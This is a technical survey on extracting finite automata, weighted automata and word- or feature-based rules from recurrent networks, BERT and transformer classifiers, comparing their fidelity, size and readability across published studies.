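Weiss and colleagues return the automaton built by L*. Its states come from the table of answers, and the regions of hidden space are used only to find counterexamples, so it describes the network's behaviour rather than mapping its hidden states. They considered returning the automaton built from the regions instead but found that it was often less accurate.

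### Small automata, large automata and one failure

In 54 further experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs on random languages whose automata had five or ten states. In 36 of them, the extraction recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. The extracted automata's average agreement with the networks was above 99 per cent in 16 of the 18 groups of experiments and between 91 and 94 per cent in the other two, both of which used LSTMs. In one of those two groups, an extraction stopped too early, at an automaton with only two states.

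Networks that had learned something messier than the intended language gave larger automata.

| Task | Network | States extracted | Agreement on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-state languages (nine networks) | GRU | 10 or 11 for eight networks, 155 for one | over 99.9% |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | LSTM | 118 | 100% |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | GRU | 441 | 100% |
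| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 134 | little better than chance |

The email network had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but L* soon found strings such as "25.net" that the network wrongly accepted as email addresses. After 178 seconds, L* proposed the automaton with 134 states, then ran out of time while refining it. This automaton was almost worthless as an explanation of the network, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could have represented what the network had learned. The counterexamples were still useful because they exposed errors that the test set had missed.

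No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses to unlimited depth, because each extra level of nesting needs more states. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a GRU trained on this language, L* produced a series of automata, each correct to one level deeper than the last. Within 400 seconds it reached a depth of eight, with 99.98 per cent agreement on the training strings. When random sampling replaced the guided search, it reached a depth of only two, with 87.12 per cent agreement. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

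### Weighted automata for probabilities

An automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot reproduce a language model's next-token probabilities. A probabilistic automaton solves this by giving each state its own next-token distribution. For instance, a start state might give "very" a probability of 0.4 and "good" 0.6. "Very" leads back to the start state, while "good" leads to a second state where the text always ends. The probability of "very very good" is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096.

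A weighted automaton is more general and can be in several states at once, to different degrees. It has a list of starting weights α, a list of final weights β and a table of transition weights A for each symbol. Its output for a string w₁w₂…wₙ is

f(w) = α A_{w₁} A_{w₂} … A_{wₙ} β

Reading a symbol multiplies the current weights by that symbol's table. The weights can be any numbers, including negative ones, so the outputs may not be valid probabilities.

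Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to extract probabilistic automata from recurrent language models. A network may produce a slightly different distribution after every string, so requiring exact matches would create endless new states. They treat two rows of the table as equal if each pair of probabilities differs by no more than a tolerance t. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.58, and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66, so the algorithm splits groups until all their members match one another and lead to the same groups. It answers equivalence queries by sampling strings from the network and the automaton.

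In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) studied networks that assign one number to a whole string. They generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1, trained LSTMs to imitate them on 9,000 strings each, and then extracted new automata from the LSTMs. When the training strings covered all patterns evenly, the mean squared error between the extracted automaton and the LSTM averaged 0.00044 in the better of their two settings, which is a typical error of about 0.02. The automata also ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

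These networks had learned from weighted automata, which favoured the method. A simpler search for counterexamples did about equally well in a similar time, roughly 1.8 hours per extraction. Okudono and colleagues also tested the method on a function that no weighted automaton can compute, a score for balanced parentheses that rises with their depth. The extracted automata captured the pattern only to a depth of one or two, depending on how thoroughly the method searched.

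### Why fidelity has to be sampled

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a computer can check in polynomial time whether two deterministic automata accept the same strings. But in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent language models that use the common ReLU activation function and store numbers with unlimited precision, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether such a model and a probabilistic automaton assign the same probabilities to all strings.

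The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a recurrent network that simulates a program one step at a time while reading a string of a's. One neuron stays at 0 until the program stops and then becomes 1. While it is 0, the network gives probability ½ to another "a" and ½ to the end of the string, so a string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A single-state automaton can produce the same probabilities. The network's probabilities change when the neuron becomes 1, so the network and the automaton match on every string if and only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could always check whether they match would therefore solve the halting problem.

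Real networks have limited precision, so this proof doesn't apply to them directly. In principle, one could compare such a network with an automaton by going through all of the network's possible states, but in practice there are too many. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that even for networks with limited precision and valid probabilities, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and the automaton give any string up to a given length probabilities that differ by more than a chosen amount. An algorithm that did this quickly in every case could also be used to solve a large family of hard search problems quickly. They left some cases open, including networks with other activation functions. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular small network may still be easy to check.

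In practice, researchers estimate fidelity from samples or by searching for counterexamples. The digit task in the table above shows how samples can miss disagreements. The LSTM classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language, which would therefore have scored perfectly on a fidelity test using those strings. The search continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepted "aca11", although the language requires all five digits. The final automaton had 118 states and was closer to the network, but it was much harder to read.

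### From formal languages to text and transformers

Natural language has a far larger alphabet than these tasks. L* queries every symbol in every state, so an automaton with 100 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require five million queries for each column of the table. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, note that clustering scales better but loses precision, mainly because many transitions never appear in the samples. Their method fills in the missing transitions and was more precise than earlier methods on two natural-language datasets. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) uses the transition tables to give a global explanation of each word, based on how it changes the automaton's state.

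Automata were a natural choice for recurrent networks because these networks update a state of fixed size at every token. Transformers have no such state and instead use attention over all the earlier tokens. Weiss and colleagues point out that their algorithm can run on a transformer, since it needs only the outputs, but that the analogy with an automaton no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did extract deterministic automata from transformers treated as black boxes, according to *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025). Automata also play a large part in the theory of what transformers can compute, which Lin and Barcelo (2025) review in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*.

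*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to convert a transformer with a single attention layer into a weighted automaton. Attention computes a weighted average, and a recurrent process can compute the same average by updating running totals as it reads. But these totals depend on the latest token, so the process has to restart whenever a new token arrives. The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string, a column for every possible ending, and the model's output for each combination. A standard theorem links the rank of this table (the number of rows that are not combinations of others) to the number of states a weighted automaton needs.

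The table grows exponentially with the length of the strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of prefixes up to two tokens long has about 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues expect any method that captures a transformer's probabilities over a realistic vocabulary to face a similar trade-off. They have not yet tried their method on a real transformer because it would require too many computing resources.

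## How well do rules about words and phrases reproduce a text classifier?

A rule for a text classifier can test for a few words, which a reader can find in the text without running the network. It can ignore most of the vocabulary, whereas an automaton needs a transition for every token, including those that don't affect the answer. Most methods for extracting such rules date from before 2025 and target LSTMs or BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. On an easy task such as detecting spam comments, a few dozen rules can match the network on more than 90 per cent of texts. On harder tasks, hundreds or even thousands of rules often match it on only 60 to 80 per cent.

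### Splitting an LSTM's output into words

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, looked for phrases that consistently push an LSTM towards one answer. An LSTM carries a list of numbers called the cell state, c, from word to word. After the last word, T, it computes a score for each class i:

score_i = exp(W_i h_T), where h_T = o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T)

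Here W_i is the list of weights for class i, o_T is a gate that controls how much of the cell state affects the output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The probability of a class is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Because the cell state starts at zero, tanh(c_T) equals the sum of the changes in tanh(c) from one word to the next. The score is therefore a product with one factor per word:

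β_{i,j} = exp(W_i (o_T ⊙ (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_{j−1}))))

A factor above 1 raises the score for class i, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Suppose the cell state is a single number, W_i and o_T are both 1, and the input is "Great actors, wasted". If tanh(c) is 0.8 after "great", 0.8 after "actors" and −0.5 after "wasted", the factors for the positive class are 2.23, 1 and 0.27, and their product is 0.61.

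These factors can give a word credit for information that the network later discards. At each step, an LSTM's forget gate multiplies the old cell state by a number between 0 and 1 before adding anything new. If this gate is 0.1 at "wasted", little of the contribution from "great" survives to the end. Murdoch and Szlam's second version counts only what survives, which changes the factors to 1.12, 1 and 0.54 but leaves their product at 0.61. Both versions reproduce the network's score exactly but give "great" very different amounts of credit, so reproducing the score does not show how much each word mattered.

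Murdoch and Szlam found phrases by collecting runs of consecutive words whose factors all exceeded 1.1. They multiplied the factors within each phrase, averaged the product over all the phrase's occurrences, and divided the average for one class by the average for the other to score the phrase. The highest-scoring phrases included "worst customer service ever" for negative reviews and "hidden gem" for positive ones. The phrases form a decision list when sorted by score.

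The lists of patterns were tested on Yelp reviews, on single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and on WikiMovies, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia articles about films. For WikiMovies, the patterns contain a blank for a name, as in "film adapted from ___". The lists were compared with the original model on accuracy but not on fidelity, although the two accuracies limit the possible range of fidelity.

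| Task | LSTM accuracy | Pattern accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 86.5% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Film-review sentences | 87.3% | 76.2% | 63.5–88.9% |
| WikiMovies | 80.1% | 74.3% | 54.4–94.2% |

On the film-review sentences, the patterns were also less accurate than naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method that had scored 82.6 per cent in earlier work. Many of the patterns' errors came from phrases whose meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, the pattern "mess" marked a sentence as negative when it called a film a "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", while the LSTM correctly classified it as positive.

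### Skip-grams and sepsis

Each of Murdoch and Szlam's rules tests for a single phrase, so none can require two separate phrases or make an exception. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, combined several conditions in each rule:

1. Score every word in the training texts by multiplying its embedding (the vector that represents it) entry by entry with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each entry would change the network's output, and adding up the results.
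2. Average these scores over skip-grams of one to four words, with at most two words skipped. Keep the 50 most important skip-grams in each text, then the 5,000 most important overall.
3. Give each of the 5,000 skip-grams one of five values in each text: 0 if it is absent, or −−, −, + or ++ according to its score.
4. Use PART, an algorithm that builds partial decision trees and turns their branches into rules, to fit a decision list to the network's outputs.

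To test the method on a problem with a known answer, Sushil and colleagues assembled 70,000 artificial medical records from sentences in real ones. Following screening guidelines for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they labeled a record "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. One extracted rule closely resembles this definition. It labels a record "septic" if "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" are all ++ and phrases such as "no infection" are absent. The rule matched the network's output on all 17,466 training records it applied to.

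They also trained classifiers on real hospital notes and on the film-review sentences. For comparison, they fitted rules based only on whether common skip-grams were present.

| Classifier | Conditions in the rules | Fidelity (macro-F1) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records, four LSTMs | Scored skip-grams | 98.2–99.97% | 2–49 |
| | Scored single words | 97.2–99.97% | 2–51 |
| | Presence of skip-grams | 75.7–84.3% | 26–63 |
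| Discharge notes | Scored skip-grams | 97.9% | 16 |
| | Presence of skip-grams | 61.7% | 825 |
| Other hospital notes | Scored skip-grams | 77.3% | 196 |
| Film-review sentences | Scored skip-grams | 80.2% | 87 |

Sushil and colleagues put the gap on the artificial records at nearly 15 points, with a range of 14 to 23 for individual networks. Some of the gap may come from information that a reader of the text doesn't have. A reader can check whether "infection" is absent, but has to run the network on that text and compute the gradients to find out whether it is ++. The scores are also relative to the class the network predicted, so they may contain clues to the output that the rules should reproduce. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from these advantages and how much from a better choice of phrases.

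Skip-grams added almost nothing to fidelity over single words, even though the labels depended on negation. Sushil and colleagues prefer skip-grams because they are easier to interpret. In a single-word rule, "no" might be ++ with no indication of what it negates, while a skip-gram rule contains "no infection".

The rules for discharge notes were useful for auditing the classifier. The first rule predicts "septic" when the skip-gram "sepsis major surgical" is ++, which indicates that the classifier was using direct mentions of the diagnosis. About 70 per cent of the septic patients' notes contained such a mention, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Sushil and colleagues suggest deleting these mentions and training a new classifier.

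An earlier method called Anchors combines rules for individual predictions into a global list. With ten rules, its fidelity on the film-review sentences was 70.3 per cent. One of these rules marks a sentence as negative if it contains "the", and another marks it as positive if it contains "a". Both rules are easy to check, but neither plausibly explains why a review is favorable or unfavorable.

### Grammar rules for BERT

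Rules can generalize beyond particular words by testing grammatical categories. *Global reconstruction of language models with linguistic rules* (Binder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to two BERT models that label individual words. One marks aspect terms, the things a reviewer comments on, such as "fish", and the other marks sentiment terms, such as "good". One extracted rule labels an adjective as a sentiment term if its subject is a proper noun, as with "friendly" in "John is friendly" and "amazing" in "the BurgerBarn is amazing". In the restaurant reviews, this rule accounts for around 350 sentiment terms and matches BERT's output in 89 per cent of cases.

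The researchers used 150,000 sentences each from Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon laptop reviews. They generated every rule that occurred at least ten times in the training sentences, then added rules one at a time, each only if it improved F1 on separate validation sentences. F1 suits this task better than the agreement rate because BERT marks only about one word in ten as an aspect term.

They compared four kinds of rule set, and the scores below are for the restaurant reviews.

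| Conditions | Aspect terms: rules | Aspect terms: F1 | Sentiment terms: rules | Sentiment terms: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of one word | 27 | 58.4% | 15 | 65.9% |
| Categories of up to two related words | 2,791 | 66.0% | 1,787 | 69.9% |
| One specific word | 1,169 | 75.0% | 757 | 76.8% |
| Up to two related specific words | 9,770 | 78.2% | 5,627 | 81.7% |

Binder and colleagues conclude that fidelity and comprehensibility conflict. They suggest the second kind of rule set as the best balance because its 2,791 rules for aspect terms use only 237 different categories and relations, while the third kind uses 1,169 different words. But few people could read 2,791 rules, and the plain word list is shorter and has higher fidelity. The smallest set is short enough to read, but only 44 per cent of the words it marks as aspect terms are ones that BERT also marks.

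Binder and colleagues also searched the rules for signs of discrimination, such as conditions about gender or origin, and found none. This is weak evidence that BERT itself does not discriminate, because the rule sets miss 14 to 34 per cent of the terms that BERT marks and could easily omit a bias that affects only a few reviews.

### Logic programs from explainers that disagree

Many tools score each word in a text by its influence on one prediction. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, tried to build global rules from these local explanations. They first checked whether the tools gave similar scores, applying seven of them to BERT classifiers on nine datasets and averaging each word's scores over many texts. For most pairs of tools, the averages had little or no correlation. There was no correlation even between LIME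 and SHAP, which both alter the text and measure how the output changes.

Summing each word's scores instead of averaging them made the tools appear to agree. A sum lets a word with little influence that occurs 5,000 times outrank a very influential word that occurs ten times, so every tool ranks the same common words highest.

To build a program, Agiollo and colleagues take the K words that a single tool scores highest for each class, and pairs of these words that occur in order within five tokens. They record which of these each text contains, then train a decision tree to predict BERT's output. Each path through the tree becomes a clause, and the clauses apply in order. One program for YouTube comments associates spam with "subscribe", the misspelling "suscribe" and "org", which comes from web links.

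| Dataset | Tool and K | Fidelity | Clauses | Conditions per clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | SHAP, 50 | 43.2% | 14 | 5.2 |
| | LIME, 50 | 88.0% | 32 | 6.7 |
| | LIME, 150 | 94.0% | 57 | 9.4 |
| | LIME, 250 | 92.8% | 68 | 13.0 |
| Tweets on the 2016 US election | SHAP, 50 | 67.6% | 16 | 4.1 |
| | LIME, 50 | 73.6% | 64 | 7.8 |
| | LIME, 250 | 76.7% | 131 | 10.8 |
| | Gradient, 250 | 76.8% | 369 | 17.9 |

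The tweets came with labels for moral values such as fairness and loyalty, which are harder than spam to identify from single words. On tweets about Hurricane Sandy, no program exceeded 63 per cent.

High scores can also be misleading. On the spam text-message collection, 18 of the 35 combinations of tool and K had a fidelity between 86 and 87 per cent. About 87 per cent of its messages are legitimate, so a program that labelled every message "not spam" would score about as well.

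Agiollo and colleagues propose using fidelity to identify the more reliable tools, which would favor LIME in most cases. But a word can predict BERT's output without influencing it, as in the earlier example of "tedious" and "overlong". On the election tweets, the last two programs in the table have almost the same fidelity, although one has nearly three times as many clauses. Fidelity is therefore no reason to prefer either as an account of what BERT does.

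*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that detect harmful text. On a set of simple safety tests, the programs matched 99 per cent of Llama Guard's verdicts but only 22 per cent of Granite Guardian's. On XSTest, a dataset that tests for excessive caution, the program for Llama Guard had a fidelity of 63 per cent but an F1 of only 0.08, which suggests that it reproduced very few of the verdicts in one class.

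They also asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. Participants who had seen the word-based program were right 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Those who had seen rules about broader concepts, produced by Gajcin and colleagues' own method, did about as well, at 60 per cent. Participants may have struggled with the word-based programs partly because those programs matched the two judges on only 52 and 63 per cent of XSTest.

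### Reducing the number of inputs

Another way to get short rules is to reduce the number of words before extracting the rules. In *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, Mereani and Howe (2019) calculated an exact logical formula for networks with few yes-or-no inputs (ten inputs have only 1,024 combinations). For networks with more inputs, they used sampling to approximate the formula. On data about cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts malicious code into web pages, the approximate rules were about as accurate as the network.

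In *Rule Extraction from Fake News Classifiers*, Iqbal and Howe (2026) used a fake-news dataset with 12,569 input dimensions. If each were a yes-or-no feature, the number of possible inputs would have 3,784 digits. They examined whether classification needs all the dimensions, then used a pedagogical method to extract a logical formula over a reduced set. The reduction makes a readable formula possible. But if the original network still responds to a discarded word, the formula can capture that effect only through other words that tend to occur with it.

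### More rules, smaller gains

For a given classifier and type of condition, larger rule sets usually have higher fidelity, but the gains soon shrink. On restaurant reviews, Binder and colleagues raised F1 for sentiment terms by 4.9 points by increasing the number of rules about specific words from 757 to 5,627. On YouTube data, Agiollo and colleagues' largest LIME program did slightly worse than a smaller one. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of words in their rules from 1 to 32, average fidelity on five tasks rose from 61.4 to 74.6 per cent, still below the 91.6 per cent they reached with 16 internal features.

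Essay scoring shows a similar trade-off between fidelity and readability. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compares several ways to reproduce a transformer's scores from observable features of the essays. Small linear formulas fitted only moderately well. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, accounted for 81 to 95 per cent of the variation in the scores, but a person could not follow it by hand.

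Across classifiers, a longer list of rules can have lower fidelity. Sushil and colleagues needed 16 rules to reach 97.9 per cent on discharge notes, but 196 rules reached only 77.3 per cent on the other hospital notes. A short list is enough when a classifier relies on a few telltale words. A long list with mediocre fidelity suggests that the available conditions don't fit what the network responds to, and adding more of the same kind may not help much.

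Large programs can also lose their speed advantage over the neural model. On tweets about Black Lives Matter, Agiollo and colleagues' largest LIME program took 0.235 seconds per tweet, while BERT took 0.028 seconds on the same processor.

### Conditions on absent words

Many of the extracted rules depend on words that a text does not contain, and sometimes their absence is informative. In the sepsis rules, one condition is that "no infection" is absent. This excludes negated mentions, as the true labeling rule does. Binder and colleagues' format allows such exceptions, but they left negation out of their experiments to keep the rules simple. This may be one reason their broadest rules mark so many words that BERT doesn't.

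Other conditions of this kind are by-products of how the algorithm builds the list. One of Sushil and colleagues' rules for film reviews gives "negative" if "dull" is ++ and "worst", "stupid", "pointless", "mess" and several other unfavorable words are absent. The rule probably lists these absences because the tree had already separated out the sentences with those words, and the rule includes each "no" on the path to "dull". Read literally, though, the rule counts the absence of "stupid" towards a negative label.

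Ordered lists contain the same kind of condition implicitly. One of Agiollo and colleagues' YouTube programs has 32 clauses. The last labels a comment as spam, but only if none of the previous 31 applied, so a reader has to keep all of them in mind to understand it fully.

Editing the text can help tell the two kinds apart. Changing "infection" to "no infection" in a medical record should change the network's prediction if the exception is real. Adding "stupid" to a review that already contains "dull" stops the "dull" rule from applying, but is unlikely to make the network's prediction less negative.

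## Do rules work better over a model's internal features than over its words?

Rules usually match a text classifier's predictions much better when their conditions refer to features inside the network instead of words in the text. One reason is that a network can respond in the same way to many different wordings. For example, "dreadful", "a waste of two hours" and "I want my money back" may all activate the same neuron. They share no words, so a rule based on words needs a separate condition for each. The neuron can also respond differently when a phrase follows "not". The drawback is that a person can't tell whether a neuron is active just by reading the text.

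NEUROLOGIC (2025) extracts rules about neurons and then looks for the words that activate those neurons, while J-Miner (2026) starts with internal features that already have names from the model's vocabulary.

### Turning neurons into predicates

To choose the threshold for each neuron, NEUROLOGIC takes one class at a time, tries every activation value in the data and computes

purity = (share of texts in the class at or above the threshold) + (share of other texts below it)

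It keeps the threshold with the highest sum. Suppose neuron 12 is at or above 0.4 in 90 per cent of sad tweets and below 0.4 in 80 per cent of other tweets. Its purity at that threshold is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A perfect detector scores 2, and a neuron unrelated to the class scores about 1.

The method then takes the neurons with the highest purity, 15 per class in the main experiment. Each text turns some of these predicates on, and each on-off pattern found in the class becomes a clause of a DNF rule. With three predicates, one sad tweet might give the clause p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ ¬p₃ and another p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃. Joined by OR, these clauses simplify to p₁ ∧ p₂. NEUROLOGIC uses a decision tree to remove unneeded predicates like p₃, a step called distillation.

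The method's developers tested it on DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT with about 66 million parameters. They used the model to classify tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness, and extracted a separate rule set from each layer.

| Layer | Clauses, all four classes | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 38.92% |
| 2 | 226 | 43.70% |
| 3 | 280 | 62.84% |
| 4 | 245 | 66.92% |
| 5 | 149 | 78.89% |
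| 6 | 114 | 80.58% |

DistilBERT's accuracy was 80.59 per cent, almost the same as that of the layer-6 rules. The clauses averaged fewer than five predicates and had hardly any negations. Similar accuracy does not establish fidelity, however, because two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on as few as 61 per cent of tweets, by the bound given earlier.

Layer 6 is also the last layer, so only a short calculation separates its activations from the label. Its rules describe how the label follows from the final features, but not how the network computed those features from the tweet. Rules for the first two layers start much closer to the words but are far less accurate.

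### From neurons back to keywords

To link its rules to words, NEUROLOGIC masks one word of a tweet at a time and runs the network again. If a predicate in the rule changes, the method treats the word as a cause of that predicate. It then records the word's position with templates such as "at the end of the sentence", "after the subject" or "anywhere". For one layer-6 neuron linked to sadness, masking "sad" changed the predicate in 25 of 31 cases.

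Each pair of a word w and a template t receives the score

s = log((N + 1) / (d + 1)) × (flips / occurrences)

where N is the number of tweets, d is the number that contain w, and "flips" counts the occurrences of the pair in which masking changed a predicate. The logarithm gives less weight to very common words. Pairs that score at least 0.03 become the grounded rules.

In the first two layers, the top rule for sadness depends mostly on words such as "the", "i" and "of" in particular positions. By layer 6 its keywords include "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare", which are much easier to interpret. However, masking a word tests only whether the predicate depends on it in that tweet, while a keyword rule treats the word as enough to make the predicate true. "Sad" might activate the neuron in "so sad today" but not in "not sad at all", and a keyword rule for "sad" would fire on both.

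The grounded keywords for sadness had an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, a general-purpose list of emotion words. Both scores appear to measure agreement with the tweets' emotion labels rather than with DistilBERT's answers, so they reflect task performance, not fidelity. EmoLex is also an easy baseline because nobody had fitted it to these tweets. Its sadness list includes "terrorism" and "feeling". Keywords learned directly from the labelled tweets would have been a fairer comparison.

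Subtracting 0.499 from 80.58 per cent would not give the loss from grounding, because 0.499 is an F1 score for one class and 80.58 per cent is an accuracy over four classes. But the higher figure is for rules about neurons, and nothing in this test shows that the readable keywords come close to it.

### Reading words from inside the network

J-Miner names internal features with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the network multiplies this vector by a weight matrix, W_U, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the vector from an earlier layer. It works well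 in layers near the output but less well in earlier ones, where the network may encode the same information differently.

The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier vector into the form used at the last layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the lens uses

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. The readout for a vector h_ℓ is then

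lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. W_U takes the first as the score for "good" and the second as the score for "bad", and the later layers swap the two numbers. Given the vector (2, 1), the logit lens ranks "good" first. The Jacobian lens changes the vector to (1, 2) and ranks "bad" first, as the network would.

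The top words in a readout are those that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, on average over many contexts. They may not appear in the input or the output. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" partway through the word "crookedly".

A concept can also appear in the readout when the model is told to ignore it, though less often than when it is told to think about it. So a readout of "bad" does not establish that the text calls anything bad. The lens can read out only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

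Replacing all the later layers with one fixed table is an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the table gives the best linear prediction of the average later output if the activations follow a normal distribution. Real activations do not follow one exactly, and the later layers are not linear. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the resulting error was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

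### From readouts to a scorecard

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate language model with 0.8 billion parameters for each of six two-way classification tasks, including spam, toxicity and the sentiment of tweets. J-Miner extracts rules from each classifier as follows:

1. Apply the lens at every token of the text, in layers from about 60 per cent of the way through the network onwards, and read the last layer directly. Keep the top three words each time.
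2. Discard words from the prompt and words that name the answer, such as "positive" or "toxic".
3. Turn each remaining word into a yes-or-no variable, which is on if the word appears anywhere in the readouts for that text.
4. Rank the variables by how differently they behave in the two classes, and keep the top 16.
5. Fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answers from these variables.

The ranking uses the gap

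Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

where π₁(v) and π₀(v) are the shares of texts in each predicted class for which variable v is on. Suppose "bad" is on for 70 per cent of the tweets that the classifier labels negative and 20 per cent of those it labels positive, a gap of 0.5. The rule "if 'bad' is on, negative; else positive" reproduces 70 per cent of the negative labels and 80 per cent of the positive ones, an average of 75 per cent. In general, the best rule with one variable has an average fidelity over the two classes of ½ + Δ/2. NEUROLOGIC's purity score measures much the same thing, since a purity of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of 0.5.

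J-Miner ranks variables one at a time because finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. Gao and colleagues prove this by translating the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest groups that together include every person, into the problem of finding that set. Each group becomes a variable, and each person becomes an input with the answer "yes" in which only the variables for that person's groups are on. One more input has the answer "no" and every variable off. To separate a person's input from the "no" input, a perfect rule must use the variable for at least one of that person's groups. The smallest perfect rule therefore uses as many variables as the smallest cover has groups.

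J-Miner can produce two kinds of rule. One joins up to five variables or their negations with AND and OR. The other is a scorecard, which adds up weights:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Here c_j is 1 if variable j is on and 0 if it is off, w_j is its weight, and b is a starting score. The answer is "positive" if z is above zero.

One of the test tweets reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", and the classifier labels it negative. The readouts include "bad", "worse" and, at "soooo", "amazing". In the scorecard, "amazing" has a positive weight and the other two have negative weights. If b were 0.5 and the weights were +1, −2 and −1.5, the score would be 0.5 + 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2. With the fitted weights it is −2.255, so the scorecard's label is also "negative". Gao and colleagues fitted the scorecard by logistic regression, in which a score of −2.255 means a probability of about 9 per cent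 for "positive". The five-condition rule gives the same label because its output is "positive" only when "bad" and "worse" are off.

A scorecard over yes-or-no variables is still a fixed rule, and one could rewrite it in DNF, but the result might be unreadable. If all 16 variables had the same weight and any eight "yes" values were enough for a "positive" prediction, the DNF would need 12,870 clauses.

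### Sixteen features against sixteen words

A single internal variable reproduced 76.7 per cent of the classifiers' answers on average, and 16 variables reproduced 88.8 per cent.

| Rule | Mean fidelity on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 53.7% |
| Scorecard, 16 words from the text | 71.7% |
| Scorecard, 1 internal variable | 76.7% |
| Scorecard, 2 internal variables | 81.1% |
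| AND/OR rule, up to 5 internal variables | 86.0% |
| Scorecard, 16 internal variables | 88.8% |

The scores for 16 internal variables ranged from 75.0 to 98.3 per cent depending on the task. The internal and word scorecards differ only in the source of their conditions, so that source accounts for the 17-point gap. The advantage also appeared in larger Qwen models and in Gemma, Llama and Phi models. In 24 combinations of task and classifier, internal variables beat words by 11.5 to 35.5 points. The advantage was much smaller, at 0.7 to 4.6 points, on three tasks with more than two possible answers.

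Internal variables are not automatically better than words. When Gao and colleagues chose 16 at random, typical fidelity was only about 68 per cent, slightly below that of the scorecards with well-chosen words. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), results also depended heavily on the choice of readout words. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would write a particular marker in its reply. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reply with the marker scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance level. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, while a longer word list reached 0.717.

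The comparison with words is fair in the number of conditions, but these conditions take more work to check. As with the scored skip-grams in the sepsis rules, a reader has to run the network to find out whether the variable "bad" is on, and that computation already includes interpreting the words in context. A short rule over such variables can be accurate because the variables contain most of the complexity.

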